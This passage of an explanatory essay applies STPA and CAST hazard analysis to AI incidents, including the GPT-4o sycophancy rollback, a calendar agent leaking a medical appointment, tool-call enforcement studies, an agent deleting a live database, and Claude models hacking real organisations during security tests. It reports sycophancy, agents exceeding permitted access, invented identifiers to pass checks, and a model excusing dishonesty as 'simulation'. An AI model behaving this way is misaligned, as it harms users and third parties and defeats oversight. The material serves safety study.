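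A testable constraint might therefore be that collective diversity must stay above 0.54, which is 90% of the unaided level. With these values, a pilot with a tenth of users would pass, and a release to half of them would fail. Nobody could detect the problem by studying one film-maker, so the boundary would have to include a population of users.

Nguyen and colleagues studied text, so image services would need their own measure. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) presents a tool for varying a set of generated images and checking its diversity. Its participants chose topics as different as the poses of a falling monkey and a logo for an AI start-up, which suggests that the relevant kind of variety depends on the task. Product design also affects diversity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people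 moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working with it, and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. Testing only the model's first answers would therefore overstate the hazard.

### Who names and ranks the losses

Defenders of STPA can also reply that the method requires stakeholders to name the losses before the analysis begins and allows them to rank the list. If artists care more about variety than speed, analysts know to look for a measure of variety first. Ranking cannot make a loss testable, but it shows which losses are worth the effort of trying to measure.

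Setting a boundary also keeps the work manageable. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies a modified STPA to a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. Hong and colleagues deliberately looked beyond the usual boundary and considered 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses. With a language model's help, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Leveson and Thomas suggest regrouping once a list exceeds about seven to ten hazards. Hong and colleagues designed controls for three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring and no way to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the hazard that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which most hikers would probably have ranked higher.

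The ranking of losses depends on who does it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and filings by Google's parent company disclosed no matching risk. Companies write these filings for investors and may track other risks privately. Still, a list of losses that a company draws up alone could easily have the same gap.

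Including other people in the analysis is possible but demanding. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) involved people with an indirect stake in public-sector algorithms. Because STPA is complex, the researchers asked them only to map the system, then used the maps in a full analysis.

Wider participation may not produce agreement either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns from 24 AI risks. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Overreliance and unsafe use, the council's main problem, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in their severity ratings. Leveson and Thomas accept losses defined by management, regulators or customers, so three teams could follow the method correctly and still analyse the same assistant from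 different lists of losses.

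## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

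Nobody appears to have published a STAMP or CAST analysis of the episode. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses it as an example, but with a different framework. The control structure and unsafe control actions below are therefore a new application of the method to the published facts. OpenAI did not describe the event in these terms.

### From rollout to withdrawal

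OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained. One jokingly suggested opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

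By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

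The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips once user ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight, even though the individual scores stay the same.

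### What the reviewers knew

OpenAI's reviewers saw generally good results from offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and from an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in this test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

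OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a procedure it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. The reviewers had to choose between good quantitative results and a few testers' impressions, and they launched the update, which OpenAI later said was "the wrong call".

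### The control structure of a consumer chatbot

CAST investigators draw the control structure as it was at the time of the loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that they can start from an STPA if one already exists. Here the structure has to come from OpenAI's description and the newspaper's interviews. The boundary includes both the company and its users because the analysis is about the model's effect on users.

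Leadership and the launch reviewers, at the top, decide which version to release and when to withdraw it. Below them, the training team controls the model by choosing reward signals and their weights. The model answers the users, who are at the bottom.

Evaluation scores and testers' comments go back up to the reviewers. The training team turns user ratings into a reward signal, and the reviewers also see those ratings, along with usage data, in the A/B results.

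The diagram shows ratings as feedback, because a user who clicks thumbs-up is not giving an order. But once OpenAI used the ratings as a reward signal, they had much the same effect as commands. Users collectively changed how the model behaved, although none of them intended to.

OpenAI used similar user ratings to train the model and to evaluate it in the A/B test, which also made the test a weaker check. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, and the test will favour that model for the same reason. The test could still have caught a model that users disliked, but it was badly suited to catching excessive flattery that users liked.

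### Four unsafe control actions

The hazard is that ChatGPT validates users' beliefs or plans even when they are false or unwise. Losses could include harm to users' mental health and damage to OpenAI's reputation. Four commands contributed to the hazard or prolonged it.

| Unsafe control action | Missing or misleading feedback |
|---|---|
| UCA-1: The training team adds user ratings as a reward signal when the combined changes weaken the restraint on sycophancy | Each change had looked beneficial on its own |
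| UCA-2: The launch reviewers do not require a sycophancy evaluation when the company already knows of the risk | Research on emotional reliance did not feed into launch decisions |
| UCA-3: The launch reviewers approve the update when testers have raised a concern that no evaluation covers | Evaluations and user trials looked good |
| UCA-4: OpenAI restores the March version when that version is also sycophantic | There was no launch evaluation to compare how sycophantic the two versions were |

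UCA-1 resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander because in both cases, parts that seemed acceptable separately interacted badly. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but not for the property that the combination had changed.

UCA-2 explains why. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. But the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. A chatbot that tells someone their bad business plan is brilliant would pass both kinds of test. A sycophancy evaluation was feasible, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

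The evidence on UCA-3 conflicts. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The right remedy depends on what the reviewers heard. If they heard only that the model felt off, they needed a better way to turn impressions into specific warnings. If they heard the word "sycophancy", they gave too little weight to a warning that was already specific enough, and a clearer report form would not have helped.

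The evidence for UCA-4 is the newspaper's reporting and a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it may well have been, compared with HH. But missing feedback is only part of the explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

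The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so these cases should not all be attributed to it. The article describes ChatGPT agreeing uncritically with some people throughout the spring and summer.

### Why user approval was a poor signal

A rating records how someone feels about one response, usually right after reading it, but the harm from a chatbot that always agrees may take weeks to appear. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

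The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may also be the least likely to complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' accounts of ChatGPT's flattery. Many found it irritating rather than harmful, but some described a dependence on the chatbot's validation that they compared to addiction. Users thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk. Thumbs-down ratings can show that a chatbot irritates people, but they may not reveal dependence, because a lonely person who is becoming dependent on the chatbot might click thumbs-up every time.

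Even if vulnerable users did complain, their complaints would be too few to show up in an average. After a later model came out in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If all seven switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

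A more serious flaw in usage data was that a reviewer could not take daily return visits as a sign that users were doing well. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used the chatbot most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Still, daily return visits could have been a warning sign for some users.

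Walsh and Schulker found a comparable flaw when they used CAST to analyze the hospital risk score, which used insurance costs as a proxy for medical need. Nobody involved had feedback on how well the model's choices worked in practice, so Walsh and Schulker proposed counting the chronic conditions of enrolled patients. An equivalent for ChatGPT would measure how users are doing after weeks of conversation, with separate results for the heaviest users.

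### Hindsight

An analyst who studies this episode already knows that the testers were right, but the reviewers had only a set of good results and a vague doubt. OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers find something slightly off in most new versions, blocking a launch whenever they do would stop most releases. If they rarely raise such doubts, ignoring them is much harder to justify.

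Analysts using CAST try to limit this bias by asking why a decision made sense to the people who made it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* illustrates the approach with Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. It was dark, the pilots' airport chart was out of date because of construction work, the two runways looked similar from where they were, and the airline had no specified procedure for comparing the compass heading with the runway's. These circumstances help explain why the pilots did not make that comparison, though it is easy to say they should have. The analysis records each controller's responsibilities, actions, beliefs and circumstances, starting with the pilots and then covering the airline, the chart supplier, the airport and the air traffic controllers.

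The same questions make OpenAI's decision easier to understand. Its staff were comparing versions of a commercial product, daily and weekly return visits had become an important measure of success, and the users who tried the update liked it. The reviewers could reasonably have believed that a popular model with good scores was a better model. Replacing them with more cautious people might have stopped this launch, but the new reviewers would still have had the same evidence.

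Hindsight also affects how analysts word the unsafe control actions. The wording "The reviewers approve the update when testers have reported sycophancy" assumes that testers reported sycophancy, which is disputed, and makes the decision look reckless. UCA-3 uses a weaker context, a concern that no evaluation covers, which reviewers could have recognised before the launch. The hindsight objection applies least to UCA-2, because OpenAI already knew of the risk and could have built a test for it without knowing how this update would turn out.

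Selecting facts is also difficult because most of them come from the company under investigation or from employees looking back. *Unsafe at any AUC* cautions that an analysis is valid only within the frame it sets. A control structure based on OpenAI's description of its launch process draws attention to evaluations and testers. The newspaper's interviews also describe pressure to compete and increase usage, which suggests that a better test might not have been enough.

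### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. The first and second of these address UCA-3 and UCA-2 directly. OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when training on feedback.

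The new evaluations were in use by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from the model's system card, where OpenAI reports its safety tests. The sycophancy score on an offline test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal, but this time it also tested the change for sycophancy. The internal tests showed no rise, according to a company announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

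In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted in conversations with people in distress, and introduces tests for emotional reliance. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that same month with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, so the pressure behind the April decision had not gone away.

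The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch is OpenAI's cancellation in September 2026 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model because it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. The promise would be harder to keep if users loved a model and only a few testers distrusted it.

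Other companies have the problem too. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study of how people ask its Claude models for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A launch test that reported only an average across all subjects could miss the high rates in these two.

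## A calendar agent with three tools

The ChatGPT update harmed people through what the model wrote to them. An agent with tools can also change things outside the conversation. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools, which found that tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

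In the five-page paper *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to identify what harm an agent could do and which rules would prevent it. They illustrate the method with an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, and they check the rules only on a formal model of that agent.

### Three acceptable calls and a leak

The agent has three tools: "list events" returns every event with its details, "update event" changes an event, and "send email" sends a message to any address. After each edit to the calendar, the agent looks for clashes, moves events and tells the people affected.

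In the example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to 1 pm the next day. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, although nobody has attacked the agent or tried to trick it.

Each call was part of the agent's job. It had to list the events to find the clash, the user had approved the move, and Bob needed to know the new time. A permission system that checked each tool separately would have allowed all three calls. The leak happened because information passed from one call to another. The list of events entered the language model's context, where it could influence everything the model wrote afterwards. The user's approval did not prevent the leak because the user had agreed only to the new time,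 not to the wording of the email.

A developer might ask a second language model to screen outgoing emails. Doshi and colleagues object that the screening model might not recognize a sensitive appointment from its title, and could also block harmless messages. An attacker can also keep trying until one message gets through. The researchers therefore want rules that make certain actions impossible, even if the agent becomes less useful.

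### From stakeholders to requirements

The analysis starts by identifying the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at a meeting are indirect stakeholders even if they never use the agent. The analysts then ask what each group values and define losses as violations of those values. Users value privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. Hong and colleagues derived losses from values in the same way for their hiking assistant.

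Next, the analysts look for behaviour that could lead to each loss, such as putting private information in an email. They decide which losses are important enough to address and write requirements for those. The example has two:

- REQ1: Notification emails contain only an event's essential details, which are its time, location, title and description. Private information, such as a personal reason for the change, stays out unless the user explicitly authorises it.
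- REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

The agent needs both requirements because it could satisfy REQ1 by never sending an email and REQ2 by forwarding the whole calendar to everyone.

This version of STPA is much shorter than the one in the *STPA Handbook*. It has no control diagram, unsafe control actions or loss scenarios, so nothing obliges the analysts to ask what happens if a particular call is missing or comes at the wrong moment. The table below does this for two of the tools. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It uses three hazards:

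- H-1: Someone has received private details of an event.
- H-2: An attendee has the wrong time for an event.
- H-3: The calendar shows an event at a time that the user has not agreed to.

| Kind | Send email | Update event |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not email Bob when it has moved their meeting (H-2) | The agent does not move the meeting when the user has agreed to 3 pm (H-3) |
| Wrongly given | The agent emails Bob when the message contains details of the medical appointment (H-1) | The agent moves a meeting when the user has refused the change (H-3) |
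| Too early or too late | The agent emails Bob about the move when the original start time has passed (H-2) | The agent moves the meeting when Bob is already on his way to it (H-2) |
| Out of order | The agent emails the new time before the calendar has accepted the change (H-2) | The agent moves the meeting before the user has answered (H-3) |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Does not apply to a one-off command | Does not apply to a one-off command |

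The leak is in the second row, and its context depends on what an earlier call returned, so an analyst who considered "send email" in isolation could easily miss it. The table has no column for "list events", which a control diagram would treat as a request for feedback that changes nothing. But the private title reaches the model through that call.

The last column also contains hazards that neither requirement covers. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but they derive no requirement from this. The table suggests requiring the user to approve each change to an event before the agent makes it.

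### Turning the requirements into rules

No program can check whether an email contains only "essential" details, because the word leaves too much to judgement. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine the two requirements into specifications:

- SPEC1: An event's details are private to everyone who is not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels. An email must not contain data that are private to its recipient.
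- SPEC2: After each update to an event, the agent must directly send one email to every attendee.

SPEC1 restricts the flow of information. One way to enforce it is to attach a list of permitted readers to every piece of data. A text that draws on several pieces may go only to people who are on all the lists. The user and Bob may both read about the meeting, but only the user may read about the appointment. For an email that draws on both, the permitted readers are

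{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

and the program refuses to send it to Bob. Unlike a screening model, the program does not need to recognise a medical term. It only needs to know who is attending what. *SPA* (2026), a later system for controlling information flow in agents, combines labels in a similar way, and a single unsuitable argument is enough for it to reject a tool call.

The word "derived" in SPEC1 is hard to interpret. The agent suggested 3 pm because the user was busy at noon, so the new time is partly derived from the appointment. Under a strict reading, the agent could not tell Bob the new time, as SPEC2 requires, unless the user's approval counted as permission to share it. Doshi and colleagues also suggest masking, in which software removes unrelated events from the model's context before the model writes the email.

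SPEC2 restricts the order of calls. It replaces "promptly" with "directly", which a program can check by looking at the next call. That call could still come an hour later, and an email that gave Bob the wrong time would also satisfy SPEC2.

A program could enforce SPEC2 by tracking which notifications the agent still has to send and refusing all other calls until the agent sends them. But refusing calls cannot make the agent send an email. If the agent stopped, the program would have to notify Bob itself or alert someone. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that likewise checks each call against earlier ones. When it refuses a call, it identifies for the agent which argument broke which rule. It also generates a policy from each task prompt, which saves developers work but makes the protection depend on the quality of that policy.

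### Enforcement outside the model

Doshi and colleagues want a program independent of the agent to intercept every tool call before it runs. The refund check in the online shop's payment system worked the same way. Brooker (2026) also uses refunds to argue for such a program. If ordinary software limits each order to one refund of no more than the purchase price, the shop knows the most it can lose, even if an attacker tricks the model.

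The program would sort actions into four tiers:

- Blocklist: It refuses them. For example, private data must not flow into "send email".
- Mustlist: It requires them. For example, the agent must email each attendee after an update.
- Allowlist: It permits them without asking the user. For example, the first notification to each attendee needs no approval.
- Confirmation: It asks the user first. For example, the user decides whether an email may include private information.

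The allowlist exists because people who have to approve every call get used to clicking "yes". Developers can make the tiers stricter or looser, but some of the paper's options would work badly for this agent. Blocking all emails once the agent has listed events would prevent it from ever notifying anyone, because it has to list events to find a clash. Asking for confirmation only when an email goes outside the organisation would, without the blocklist, have missed the leak in the example, because Bob is a colleague.

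### Missing and wrong labels

To apply these rules, the program needs information about which data are private and which tools can send data out. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling them. MCP already has four optional hints that show whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether a repeated call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels that show at least what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. The program could then stop data marked "private" from reaching a tool marked "external write", and ask the user about data marked "unsure".

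*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found that 58.8% had none of the optional hints. Developers labelled either every tool on a server or none, so the hints seem to be missing because some developers never use them, not because some tools are hard to classify.

A wrong label is worse than a missing one, because a program can be designed to treat unlabelled data as private. If the calendar tool marked the appointment "public", a program that relied on the label would let the email through. Such errors need not be malicious. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studied tools whose descriptions do not match their code, and notes that this may happen when developers change the code without updating the description. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require certification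 of labels.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) are more sceptical about what labels can do, because a server can claim to be read-only and still delete files. They advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or isolated environments. They agree with Doshi and colleagues about combinations, and cite Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The calendar agent would have all three if strangers could send the user invitations, since an invitation can contain instructions to the model. According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol group discussing it, a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in April 2026.

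### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a design in formal logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels. They define a private leak as any case where private data reach an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searches for a sequence of steps that causes such a leak.

The analyser quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but none when the rules and confirmation steps were in place. It also found that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without leaking anything. This matters because blocking every action would also have prevented leaks.

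The analyser tries every possibility up to a fixed size. This is far more thorough than running a few tests, since three tools allow 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six calls, before counting the people and events involved. But it would miss a leak that needs one step more than the limit, which the paper does not give. Alloy's users generally accept this risk because most design errors show up in small cases.

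The larger uncertainty is whether the Alloy model matches a real agent. The check assumes that the labels are correct, that every call reaches the program and that the tools do only what their descriptions allow. In the Alloy model, a label marks each message as private or not. In practice, somebody has to decide whether "I have to be at the clinic at noon" is private, and the answer may depend on who reads it.

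*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) raises a different objection, that rules derived from STPA require analysts to list the hazards at design time. It proposes checking each action against the current state of the system instead. That would help with facts that change, such as who is attending a meeting, but someone still has to decide in advance which states are unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with narrow tasks, partly because safety requirements for general-purpose agents are hard to state.

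### Tests on working agents

Doshi and colleagues planned to build a program that intercepts real tool calls. Largely the same group soon tested one and reported the results in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). They used three existing benchmarks, in which an agent handles airline bookings, acts as a voice assistant in a car or works with medical records. Every agent had the full rules in its instructions. The researchers ran each benchmark with and without a program that also enforced the rules.

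| Task | Model | Runs that broke a rule without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, with users trying to break the rules | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

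With enforcement, no run broke these rules, because the program rejected every offending call. The agents also stayed at least as useful, which the design did not guarantee. The improvements were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical records, but not for the airline. Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals help because the agent learns what was wrong and can try again. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may break fewer rules.

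*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reported less encouraging results. Its checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. Whether an agent can still finish its task after a refusal may therefore depend on how clearly the refusal explains the problem and how many attempts the agent has left.

In the same study, most violations by the more capable agents were "integrity leaks". According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, the model in these cases invents user identifiers to get past identity checks. The airline rules tested by Hong and colleagues could be vulnerable to this. Before cancelling a ticket, their program compares the ticket's owner with a user number that the agent supplies, so an agent that supplied the owner's number would pass the check no matter who was asking. Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*,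 avoids the problem by relying only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, not on the model's own claims.

Hong and colleagues also examined how many rules a program could enforce. After excluding statements that were not really requirements on the agent, they found that a program could enforce 93 out of 126, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed controls on information flow or the order of calls, and simple checks were enough for the rest. Both of the calendar agent's specifications need such controls, so it may be an unusually hard case. The benchmarks may also contain too few leaks between tools, since their authors mostly wrote rules about single actions.

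The remaining rules covered things like tone, invented information and common sense. Under one rule, the airline's agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A program cannot reliably recognise an explicit request. It could keep the compensation tool locked until the customer replied with exactly the word "compensation", but many customers with a fair claim would never type it.

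STPA had only a small part in these tests. For the medical-records agent, an automated version of the method produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers kept a random 4%, then cut these to 38 by merging and further sampling. That was reasonable for building a benchmark, but a hospital could not do the same because it might discard the most important requirement. Choi warns that if people wrote and maintained all the rules by hand, they would replace the model as the bottleneck.

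Others have built parts of the scheme. *Runtime Policy Enforcement for MCP-Based LLM Agents*, by Wang, Zhu and Li, describes a program that intercepts tool calls and uses labels for trust and sensitivity. In one test, the program cut the success rate of attacks from 40% to 5%, but the test did not cover accidental leaks like the one in the calendar example. Google Cloud already sells customers a simple blocklist, and its *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how to stop MCP tools from changing chosen resources.

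### A coding agent that deleted a live database

An agent can cause harm without using a tool made for the harmful action, as an accident in April 2026 shows. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database while working on a task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes.

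SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes the nine-second sequence, which began when a credential did not match. The agent looked for a workaround without asking anyone. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command went through an older interface that lacked a safety check, and it deleted the database along with the backups, which were on the same storage volume.

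The founder of PocketOS, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Railway had given no warning that the token could also delete storage. Railway later recovered the data, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

In STPA terms, the agent's unsafe control action was deleting a storage volume while a live service depended on it. Coding agents routinely read files, use tokens and send requests, so the steps before the deletion would have looked as ordinary as listing events. The four tiers might not have stopped the deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, reproduces the command, a general-purpose web request with the deletion written inside it. A program that checked only the tool's name would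 have detected only that the agent was running a command, which coding agents do routinely.

*ActPlane* (2026) tries to close this gap by enforcing rules in the operating system, which can detect the programs that an agent starts indirectly. In its tests, it resolved 2 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included checks on tool calls.

Railway could impose the most dependable constraints in this case. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently removing anything a customer deletes, delays the deletion of backups and is making it easier to limit what a token can do. These measures work whether the command comes from an agent or an engineer, and they do not depend on labels. But they do not protect files on someone's own computer. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law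 professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

A delay would have helped the calendar agent's user much less. Railway could restore a deleted database, but nobody can take back private information once Bob has read it, so a rule about that information has to work before the agent sends anything.

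## Test agents that acted as if real networks were simulated

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, treating those systems as part of the exercise. Unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which misjudged what one command would do, these models misjudged which computers they were allowed to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which reports experiments on why the models acted as they did. Neither account uses STAMP, so treating the incidents as cases of a flawed process model is a new application of the method. Nearly all the facts come from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily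 on other language models to classify the results. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate the incidents itself.

### Four incidents

All the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic runs them before a release to measure how well a model can hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Another company, Irregular, built the practice networks. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which machines the model was allowed to attack.

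- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, intending its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when that machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company.
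- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs, copying user data and altering records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later broke into a third party's machine.

### Where a model's working beliefs come from

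A brake computer keeps its process model in a few variables that engineers can look up, such as wheel speed, but a language model has no such list. What it treats as true depends on its training and on the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and any stored notes or summaries. All of these played a part in the incidents.

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, and the company suspects that this inclines them to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming that a website was not real. The website was indeed fake, but the model also used this excuse in environments that were real. The instructions made a simulation seem more likely by ruling out internet access.

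Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also found it in the research model and Opus 4.7.

Stored memory can also change what a model treats as true. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work and produced too much text for a model to process at once, so software periodically condensed the earlier part. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged this possibility after the software first condensed the text, but did so about 40% of the time after the second round, although the network was the same.

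Tool results were the one source that could have corrected the others, because they came from the network itself.

### Four faults in a process model

A process model can be wrong because someone supplied false information, feedback was missing, feedback was out of date, or the controller discounted correct feedback. The *STPA Handbook* lists similar causes. Separating them matters because a clearer instruction might fix one but not another. The table sorts the incidents by cause and covers the people who ran the tests as well as the agents.

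| Controller | Working belief | What was true | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The network was a simulation | It was the public internet | False information, then correct feedback discounted |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants | The machines belonged to unrelated organisations | False information, out-of-date instructions, then correct feedback discounted |
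| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real and had probably agreed to take part | The company had not agreed | Missing information about permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The outside machines were part of the exercise | They belonged to a third party | Missing information about which machines were in scope |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The practice network was isolated | It had internet access | Missing checks and live monitoring |

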